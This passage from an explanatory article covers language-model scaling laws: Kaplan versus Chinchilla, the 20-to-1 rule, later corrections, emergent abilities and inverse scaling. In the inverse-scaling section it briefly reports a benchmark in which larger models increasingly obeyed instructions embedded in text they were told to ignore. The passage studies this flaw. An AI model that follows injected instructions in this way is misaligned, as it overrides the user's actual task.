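A smaller experiment controlled for more of these differences. For 10²¹ operations, Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and the training-curve method gives about 2.9 billion. Hoffmann's team trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model had the lower final loss. This is direct evidence for the new rule, though the experiment used less than one five-hundredth of Gopher's training compute.

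### Where "20 tokens per parameter" comes from

Many people know the paper for a rule of thumb that Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, call the "20-to-1" heuristic: a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If N and D both grow as the square root of C, the ratio between them stays constant. The ratio itself comes from the training runs. Dividing the recommended tokens by the parameters in Hoffmann and colleagues' projections gives the following:

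| Parameters | Training curves | IsoFLOP | Parametric fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

Under this rule, D = 20N, so C = 120N² and the best N is the square root of C/120. Gopher's budget gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's parameter and token counts. A model the size of GPT-3 would need about 4 trillion tokens, at least twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

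Hoffmann and colleagues' parametric fit doesn't support a constant ratio of training tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues traced this to a fitting procedure that stopped too early, and their corrected fit gives a ratio of about 20.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the text and the tokenizer, so 20 is not a universal constant. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a stable ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for models trained on two newer collections of web text. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) compares tokenizers that pack different amounts of text into a token. It finds that the best number of bytes per parameter stays nearly constant, so the best number of tokens per parameter falls as tokens get longer.

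The rule minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute, and van Duijn and colleagues stress that it is optimal only in this sense. It leaves out the compute used to run the model after training. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so the two totals are equal once the model has processed about three times as many tokens in use as in training.

A developer who expects heavy use can save computation overall by training a smaller model for longer. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds the computation used to run the model to the Chinchilla formula. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. A 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text would reach the same loss with 28% less total computation.

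Many developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. The research group Epoch AI lists 214 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 554 for Alibaba's 2024 model Qwen2.5-32B. Czech and colleagues note that developers still often train the largest model in a family near the compute-optimal ratio. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for example, was trained on 39 tokens per parameter.

The rule doesn't optimize benchmark scores either. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every benchmark the team tried, but a developer who cares about one benchmark might do better with a different split of compute between model size and training data.

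### How far the results reach

Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and tested no intermediate sizes. The largest IsoFLOP budget was about 1/190 of Gopher's. Chinchilla showed that a prediction from much smaller runs could improve on an existing model, but one success doesn't establish that 70 billion parameters was the best size or that the same exponents hold for budgets a thousand times larger.

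A power law is a straight line on log-log axes, but the best model size curved slightly downward as compute budgets grew. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the points from the training-curve method and got different slopes. They concluded that they might still be overestimating the best model size for large budgets, and left the curvature for later work.

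The formula also assumes that the text is new to the model. All the runs used to fit it made less than one pass through MassiveText as a whole. Chinchilla itself went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the largest set of web pages 1.24 times, but trained on only 13% of the code. Repetition matters more as models grow. Under the training-curve projections, a trillion-parameter model would need about 21 trillion tokens, and a developer who cannot find that much good text has to repeat some of it. The formula counts repeated text as if it were new. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) studies repeated text, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula that covers it.

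The runs also covered a limited range of ratios, with at most about 100 tokens per parameter, far fewer than many current models use. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that the loss kept falling even at the highest ratio. But when they fitted the Chinchilla formula only to their runs with 100 tokens per parameter or fewer, it overestimated how much training on more text would reduce the loss. The formula is therefore likely to predict too low a loss for a heavily overtrained model.

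## Why did the two laws disagree, and how firm are they now?

The two laws disagreed mainly because Kaplan and colleagues did not count part of the computation in their small models and used training settings that did not suit short runs. Researchers who correct these problems get something close to Chinchilla's rule. The rule has held up better than the formula behind it. The formula's constants needed correcting, and researchers now dispute its form.

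For ten times the computation, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 5.4 times larger and Chinchilla's makes it about 3.2 times larger. The gap compounds, so after a thousandfold increase the factors are 155 and 32.

### Three explanations

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on Kaplan's team using one learning-rate schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for runs of every length. They argued that this made training on less text look less effective than it is, and contributed to Kaplan's conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the exponent.

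Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to the way Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out embeddings, which make up much of a small model. If a model keeps its proportions as it grows, its embeddings grow with its width, while its other parameters grow with the cube of the width. The relation that Pearce and Song fitted to the Chinchilla models gives these figures:

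| Non-embedding parameters | Embedding parameters | Embeddings as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 10 million | 51% |
| 100 million | 22 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 5% |
| 70 billion | 196 million | 0.3% |

In a very small model, where nearly all the parameters are embeddings, doubling the total takes about eight times as many non-embedding parameters. If a developer follows Chinchilla's rule and doubles both the total parameters and the tokens, then by Kaplan's count, which excludes embeddings, the model grows eightfold and the computation sixteenfold. Since 16^0.75 = 8, model size appears to grow as computation to the power 0.75, when the exponent is really 0.50. For large models the two counts agree, and so do the exponents.

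To test this over Kaplan's whole range, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial learning curves for 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters. A power law fitted to those curves had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They then trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embedding parameters and 0.74 when they didn't. Matching the schedule to the length of the run raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall.

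The same approach largely explains why the two laws differ on how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan's team found that loss falls as C^−0.057 (C^−0.050 after adjusting for batch size), while in the Chinchilla formula the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.155 or C^−0.178, depending on the constants. When Pearce and Song fitted a power law without a floor to their artificial curves, again using Kaplan's count, they got exponents of −0.066 and −0.069.

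In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Kaplan's experiment and corrected it step by step, using more than 900 training runs. Their models had 5 million to 901 million parameters and trained on two collections of web text. The researchers started from Kaplan's raw exponent for model size, 0.88, which came from runs that all used the same batch size. Kaplan's team had lowered it to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size afterwards.

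| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer turns a model's internal numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's models reused the embedding parameters for this layer, which may be why the team left it out of its compute estimates. Looking up an embedding takes almost no computation, but the output layer uses all of its parameters for every token. Leaving it out misses more than 90% of the parameters used for every token in the smallest of Porian and colleagues' models and 8% in the largest. Pearce and Song found essentially the same problem.

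Warmup is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate rises to its peak. In Kaplan's experiment it lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. At small budgets, the best run was often no longer than the warmup, so small models needed extra text to finish it. This inflated the best amount of data at small budgets and made that amount seem to grow slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues instead made the warmup last one token per model parameter.

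Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had emphasized, made little difference to the exponent. No budget required more than 10 billion tokens, and Kaplan's schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5% by then. Matching the decay to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final set-up reached Chinchilla's exponent with a constant learning rate. Decay did lower the loss substantially, so developers still have good reason to use it. Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right about the schedule if it includes the warmup, but their test varied only the decay.

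For the last correction, Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size. With about half a million tokens in each batch, the best runs for small models had lasted only a few hundred steps. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the resulting law predicts an optimal model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

They then kept the tuned settings but went back to Kaplan's way of counting and the long warmup. This gave an exponent of 0.72, almost exactly Kaplan's published 0.73. Kaplan's adjustment for batch size had evidently corrected the optimizer problem but not the other two.

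Both papers find that counting matters most, but they disagree about whether it explains the whole gap between 0.73 and 0.50. Pearce and Song conclude from a simulation that it does, while Porian and colleagues also had to shorten the warmup to close the gap. The second account is more convincing, because Porian and colleagues recreated the original settings with about the original amount of computation, roughly a thousand times what Pearce and Song used. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) also supports the role of counting, since it reproduces the gap in two-layer models by including or excluding embeddings.

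Checking how well the law fit the data would not have revealed the mistake. When Porian and colleagues used Kaplan's settings on RefinedWeb, a straight line on log-log axes explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model size, even though its slope was far too steep. The counting errors shrank smoothly as the models grew, so they changed the slope without putting an obvious bend in the line.

### Correcting Chinchilla's constants

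Hoffmann and colleagues' parametric fit also had problems. To repeat it without the original data, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered what they could from a figure in the original paper. The figure shows each training run as a dot, whose position gives the model's size and computation and whose color gives the loss. They converted the figure to a format that stores each dot's coordinates and color as text, then matched the colors to the printed scale. This gave them 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five runs that had very little text per parameter and unusually high losses, and fitted the formula to the other 240.

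| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Corrected fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for the best N | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The original fitting program stopped too early because Hoffmann's team had it minimize the average error per run instead of the sum. Such a program adjusts the constants until further changes barely reduce the error, and averaging made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

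The same fault made the confidence intervals far too narrow. To estimate its uncertainty, the team repeated the fit on many random samples of the runs and measured how much the results varied. Each of these fits also stopped early, close to where it had started, so the results hardly varied. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of N. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the team probably had fewer than 500. The 80% interval from Besiroglu and colleagues is about 0.05 wide.

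The correction brings the parametric fit into line with the 20-to-1 rule and also changes the predicted losses. It raises the loss floor by 0.12 nats, which equals the drop in loss that the published formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation over Gopher's budget. At that larger budget, the published formula gives a loss of 1.81, slightly below the corrected floor, so under the corrected fit no model could reach that loss.

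Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the parameter counts Hoffmann and colleagues listed for their 50 model designs differ from those given by a standard formula, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. But the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter when Schaeffer's team repeated the fit with each of three plausible sets of counts.

They also deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see how errors would affect the result. Multiplying every count by the same number changes the best ratio but keeps it constant as budgets grow. Adding the same number to every count makes the ratio drift with the budget, because it changes a small model's count proportionally more than a large one's. Kaplan's omission of embeddings had a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's rule. Their tests support this conclusion for errors in the parameter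 counts, but they reuse Chinchilla's training runs and formula, so they can't establish whether the rule holds for other data or whether the formula is right.

### Is the formula itself right?

The Chinchilla formula has separate additive terms for parameters and data, so a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same number of nats in a small model as in a large one. In Kaplan's formula for N and D, the reduction also depends on the size of the model.

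In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on Farseer, a published set of 404 training runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They compared neighboring runs to estimate how the loss changes with N and D, without assuming a formula, and found that extra data helps larger models more. The Chinchilla formula fitted well in the middle of the range but was less accurate for small models trained on a lot of text and large models trained on little.

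Their alternative adds one constant, an outer exponent k:

L(N, D) = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. When k is below 1, more parameters make additional data more valuable, and more data makes additional parameters more valuable. The best values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45 on Farseer and on SK-Grid, a set of the team's own runs. The table gives the average percentage error in predicted loss for runs left out of the fit.

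| Runs to predict | Farseer, Chinchilla formula | Farseer, Skaling | SK-Grid, Chinchilla formula | SK-Grid, Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Far beyond both ranges | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

Skaling predicts clearly better just outside the fitted range, but the evidence for much larger runs is thin. On Farseer, it barely improves the predictions for the seven largest runs, and its big improvement on SK-Grid is measured on only three runs.

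The choice of formula can greatly change the recommended split. Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla and Skaling formulas to the Farseer data and extended them to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, thousands of times the largest run in the main grid. At that scale, the Chinchilla formula recommended about 380 tokens per parameter, while Skaling and the direct estimates recommended 20 to 40, close to the familiar Chinchilla rule of thumb.

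Skaling leaves open whether the best number of tokens per parameter rises or falls as budgets grow. It falls on Farseer, but the fitted constants imply that it rises on SK-Grid. On the original Chinchilla runs, k is 0.77 and the two formulas are about equally accurate. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in training settings may partly explain why parameters and data interact more strongly in some sets of runs than in others.

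The estimate of the irreducible loss, E, also depends on the formula. For Farseer, fitting the Chinchilla formula gives an E of 0.45 nats, while fitting Skaling gives 0.03. A value of k below 1 makes the rest of the loss fall more slowly, so the formula can fit the same losses with a lower E. Videau and colleagues do not take the low estimate to mean that text is almost perfectly predictable. None of the runs came close enough to the floor to show where it is, so a fitted E is not a measurement of the entropy of text.

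Other researchers are trying different ways to predict loss. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) replaces D with two quantities, the number of training steps and the batch size. Czech and colleagues list about ten published extensions of the Chinchilla formula, with terms for factors such as repeated data, data quality and numerical precision. Barkeshli and colleagues would replace the formula with a small neural network trained to predict loss from N and D, which fitted their runs better. Such a network is useful for estimating losses between existing runs, but it gives little basis for predicting losses far beyond them.

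### What a scaling law holds fixed

N and D are the only inputs to these formulas, but the constants depend on the mix of training text, the tokenizer, the architecture, and the optimizer and its settings. The formulas also assume that the model sees each piece of text only once. Barkeshli and colleagues define L(N, D) as the lowest loss achievable with any optimizer settings, but researchers try only a limited number of settings. Porian and colleagues used just one set for each combination of N and D.

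The constants vary a good deal from one set of runs to another, even with the same formula:

| Training runs | α | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.82 |
| Farseer | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| SK-Grid | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.75 |

Applying Chinchilla's constants to the Farseer models would give badly wrong loss predictions, but the implied split of compute between model size and data is more stable. In all three cases α and β are close to each other, so the best N grows as C to a power between about 0.47 and 0.51.

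Even that exponent is not universal. Porian and colleagues found 0.52 on the OpenWebText2 dataset, but they note that DeepSeek found 0.578 on it. They suspect that DeepSeek had to repeat some of the text because the dataset is small. They also cite an exponent of 0.35 for multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks than Transformers.

A better recipe can lower the loss without increasing N or D. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017, such as newer ways of encoding word positions. The two had nearly the same scaling exponent, but the modern version reached any given loss with less computation. Most of the individual changes they tested saved less than half the computation. Under the Chinchilla formula, doubling a recipe's efficiency lowers the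 loss above the floor by about 10%, the same as doubling the computation.

Some changes affect the slope too. Gundlach and colleagues also trained LSTMs, the older design that Kaplan's team had compared with Transformers. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computation as the modern Transformers to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the benefit of switching to Transformers grew with scale. Switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's also becomes more valuable as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 this switch reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7, assuming that developers followed the two rules. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for large models are long extrapolations.

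A scaling law predicts the effect of more computation if the developer changes nothing else. A law fitted to last year's training recipe can therefore underestimate how well this year's models perform, even if it described last year's models perfectly.

### How well the laws extrapolate

When the training recipe is fixed, loss changes smoothly with scale and can be predicted moderately far beyond the fitted runs. Videau and colleagues grouped the Farseer runs by their ratio of tokens to parameters and held back the eight with the most computation in each group. A simple power law with a floor, fitted separately to the lower-compute runs in each group, predicted the losses of the 112 held-back runs with an average error of 1.0%. The average error was 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula and 0.6% for Skaling.

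Porian and colleagues ran a similar test on a single new model, trained with about three times as much computation as the largest budget in their fit. Its loss matched the trend predicted from runs with a tuned optimizer. The trends from their other set-ups extrapolated poorly, so smooth scaling depends partly on tuning models well at every size.

An error of 1% or 2% in the loss can be large compared with the differences developers care about. For example, the Chinchilla formula predicted losses for Gopher and Chinchilla that were only 3% apart.

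The exact exponents, the best formula and the height of the floor are still uncertain, and the uncertainty grows as predictions move further from the fitted runs. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that their corrected fit is consistent with an optimal ratio of anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10²⁶ operations, the best model could therefore have anywhere from 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

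## Why do benchmark scores move unevenly while loss falls smoothly?

Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a benchmark tests a few abilities that may matter for only a tiny share of that text. Because of this averaging, an ability can improve a lot when the loss barely moves, or change little as the loss falls. Under a more ambitious theory, models learn discrete skills one at a time, and thousands of these small jumps add up to the smooth loss curve. The evidence for that theory is mixed.

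### One drop in loss, many different gains

Gopher and Chinchilla make a good test case, because they had similar training budgets and text but Chinchilla reached a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues gave both models the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gopher | Chinchilla | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no examples in the prompt | Trivia from memory | 52.8% | 67.0% | 14.2 |
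| TruthfulQA, no examples in the prompt | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 29.5% | 43.6% | 14.1 |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% | 10.7 |
| BIG-bench, 62 tasks | Many unusual tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% | 10.7 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% | 7.6 |
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% | 2.9 |
| HellaSwag | The most plausible continuation | 79.2% | 80.8% | 1.6 |
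| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects | 81.8% | 81.8% | 0 |

The same improvement in loss came with benchmark gains ranging from zero to 14 points. Results also varied within each benchmark. On MMLU, Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two, and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. Some of these subjects have only about 100 questions, so a few of the declines may be due to chance. On BIG-bench, it did worse on four tasks, including mathematical induction and detecting dark humor.

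In a test of matching pronouns to occupations, accuracy rose by 3.2 points for male pronouns but by 8.3 for female and 9.2 for neutral ones. The toxicity of text the models wrote without a prompt hardly changed.

The lower loss may not explain all of these gains. Besides switching optimizers, DeepMind changed the mix of training text and about 6% of the tokenizer's vocabulary. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the new tokenizer helped especially with mathematics and chemistry, though college mathematics was one of the subjects where Chinchilla did worse. Still, a forecaster could not have predicted from the loss figures that Chinchilla would gain ten points on RACE-h and none on PIQA.

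### Sudden gains

Benchmark scores can rise abruptly as models grow. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of GPT-3's results on adding three-digit numbers. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter law predicts that loss falls smoothly between those last two sizes, by only about 18%.

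A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a graph, the score stays near chance over a wide range of model scales and then rises sharply. The table shows the scale at which some abilities first appeared among the models surveyed.

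| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

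Flat benchmark scores can wrongly suggest that more scale won't help. On Word in Context, which tests understanding of word meanings, GPT-3 scored no better than chance when the prompt contained a single example. Its developers suspected the model's design, which reads text in one direction only, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both. Chinchilla also scored no better than chance. PaLM then did clearly better than chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much computation.

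Later results made the thresholds look less fixed. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice its size, had not. Wei, Tay and colleagues suggest that better training text and architectural changes may explain this. Training models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got it to work with 11 billion.

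Some of the suddenness also came from testing too few models. *Emergent Abilities* often had only about five points spread over several orders of magnitude of computation, which makes a steep but smooth curve look like a jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) plotted many more models on several of the same tasks and found smooth S-shaped curves. Other researchers blame the scoring rules for much of the effect. But a steep S-curve is still very different from a slowly falling loss, and someone who has seen only the flat beginning of the S-curve may not expect the rise.

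### Scores that get worse

Some scores fall as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks where this happens. The organizers suspected that predicting human text trains models to do badly at some tasks. They tested 99 entries on several series of models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind that contestants could not have tuned their entries to. Eleven entries won third prizes. None won the grand prize or a second prize, mainly because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world.

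Trick questions with wrong answer keys would also produce falling scores, so the organizers had people check a sample from every winning task. They agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winners by four suspected causes:

| Suspected cause | Example | What larger models tended to do | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the prompt | Memo Trap: write a quote that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy" | Answer "fonder" | GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model |
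| Imitation of human errors | Modus Tollens: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; does it follow that he has no pet? | Answer "no" | GPT-4 was almost perfect |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | NeQA: is a beagle *not* a type of dog or *not* a type of pigeon? | Overlook the "not" | The largest PaLM improved slightly but stayed below the smallest |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | Hindsight Neglect: judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet won | Judge the bet by its outcome | GPT-4 did well |

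On the Modus Tollens task, small models scored near 100% and large ones near 0%. The right answer to every question was "yes", so a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" would produce the same extremes even if the models reasoned equally well.

Accuracy scoring can't explain the results on Prompt Injection, one of the winning tasks, because the contest scored it by loss. The model has to repeat or capitalize sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Loss on the correct continuation fell until models used about 10²¹ operations in training, then rose in every series, even though overall pretraining loss kept improving. McKenzie and colleagues think small models could not do the task, medium ones learned to copy, and large ones began to follow the instructions they were supposed to ignore.

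Other declines reversed in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the eleven tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used more than four times as much training computation as any model in the original contest. Scores fell and then rose on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and still got worse on four. They suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier distractor task. On this account, small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models do the easier one and score below chance, and large models can do the intended one. This fits NeQA well, since ignoring the negation misleads a model only if it knows that beagles are dogs. But they did not test the explanation experimentally.

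A U-shape also doesn't mean that larger models have solved the task. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the tasks counted as U-shaped, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones.

The prompt can also change the direction of the trend. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one solved example, the trends on the four remaining tasks became flat or U-shaped. When the example included step-by-step reasoning, PaLM models of every size got nearly all the Modus Tollens questions right. The models and their pretraining losses had not changed, so how scores vary with scale depends on the way the models are tested as well as on the models themselves.

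TruthfulQA had a similar history. In early tests, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat human falsehoods. The largest Gopher model then beat chance on a multiple-choice version of the test, and Chinchilla scored another 14 points higher without being any larger. Hoffmann and colleagues took this gain as a sign that predicting the training text better can be enough to improve truthfulness scores. Researchers have since looked for inverse scaling with other resources. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models do worse when they use more computation to reason before answering.

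### Scores that stop moving

A score also stops rising as loss falls once models get nearly everything right. Chinchilla scored above 90% in four MMLU subjects, including sociology and international law, so later models could gain less than ten points there. In arithmetic, models went from failing to nearly perfect scores within a few years. When *Observational Scaling Laws* examined three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication in 2024, its usual cutoff for choosing smaller models included too many that were already close to perfect.

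Some scores, however, stay flat below their ceiling. GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and Megatron-Turing NLG all scored between 81% and 82% on PIQA, while the best system trained specifically for it had reached 90.1%. Lower loss on general text did little to raise their scores.

### How an average hides a new ability

Suppose one token in 10,000 in the test text depends on arithmetic, and a larger model learns to do the sums. Its loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to 0.1, which means that the probability it gives to the right token rises from 0.7% to 90%. The model has gone from almost always wrong to almost always right. The mean loss changes by

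(5 − 0.1) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0005 nats

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing only the random seed can change a training run's final loss by about 0.02 nats. Learning arithmetic changes the mean loss by one-fortieth of that. For it to change the mean loss by 0.02 nats, about one token in 245 would have to depend on arithmetic.

Measuring loss more precisely would not solve the problem, because loss is a mean and does not show which tokens improved. The Chinchilla formula puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.06 nats below Gopher's. About 120 changes like the one above would produce that difference, and so would a tiny improvement on every token. Scores on a benchmark of sums would rise greatly in the first case and perhaps not at all in the second.

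The same arithmetic allows inverse scaling. Quotations with an unexpected last word are rare, so a model that becomes more confident in the usual ending lowers its average loss, even though it does worse on Memo Trap. If the loss on one token in 10,000 rises from 1 nat to 5, the mean rises by only 0.0004 nats, which small gains on other tokens easily outweigh. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than the average for a season.

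A smooth loss curve could hide sudden changes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such changes by tracking the loss on individual examples during training and grouping the examples whose losses changed at the same time. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by loss alone separated the digit positions but missed the skill of carrying a one. A token can depend on several skills learned at different times, so its loss curve mixes their effects. When the researchers split each example's change in loss by the directions in which the model's parameters were moving, carrying appeared as a separate group with its own sudden drop in loss. The method also found interpretable groups in a model trained on English.

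These results describe how a model acquires skills during a training run, and the same pattern may not hold across finished models of different sizes, which are what scaling laws compare.

### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the averaging argument to explain why loss follows a power law. It proposes that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Under this theory, models learn the most useful quanta first, and the usefulness of the quanta follows a power law. "Quantization" here is unrelated to storing a model's parameters at lower precision.

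The power law for loss follows in a few steps:

1. Number the skills from the most to the least often used. The share of tokens that depend on skill k is proportional to 1 / k^(α+1).
2. Assume that each token depends on only one skill. Learning the skill lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a, and a and b are the same for every skill.
3. After a model has learned the first n skills, its loss is a plus (b − a) times the share of tokens whose skills it still lacks. Adding up those shares gives a total proportional to n^−α.
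4. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with N parameters learns a number of skills proportional to N. The loss above the floor then falls as N^−α, as in the Chinchilla formula.

With α = 0.34, for example, the 10,000th skill comes up 22 times less often than the 1,000th. A model that goes from 1,000 skills to 10,000 cuts its loss above the floor by 54%, in 9,000 separate drops, most of them far too small to see.

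The theory also explains why benchmark curves have different shapes. When a benchmark draws on skills from all along the list, its score rises gradually, but it jumps when the benchmark depends on one skill or on several close together.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the mechanism on artificial data. They created 500 small puzzles and made some appear far more often than others, following a power law. Each puzzle was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string is odd or even. As they gave simple networks more neurons, data or training steps, the networks abruptly solved one puzzle after another, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law. The data had exactly the structure that the theory assumes, so the experiment shows only that the mechanism can work.

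The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for the Pythia models, a public series from the research group EleutherAI. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They call the gradual cases "polygenic", by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, and suggest that these tokens draw on many quanta. But a gradual process with no quanta would look the same, and they say that this might be the simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops may also be noise, because there was only one training run per model size.

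The team also tried to find the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by how the model's parameters would have to change to improve each prediction. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing continuations of number sequences. If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow a power law with a slope of about −1.08, given how fast loss falls as the Pythia models get larger. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

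This agreement is a weak test, although Michaud and colleagues find it encouraging. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to α = 0.24, about three times the measured value of 0.083. The margin of error covers α from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes the parameter exponents of both Kaplan and Chinchilla.

The theory's prediction for data is more specific, and it does less well. If a model needs to see a certain number of examples to learn a skill, the exponent for data should be α / (α + 1), which is always smaller than the exponent for parameters. The fits discussed earlier allow a rough check:

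| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent predicted by the theory | Data exponent measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Farseer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| SK-Grid | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

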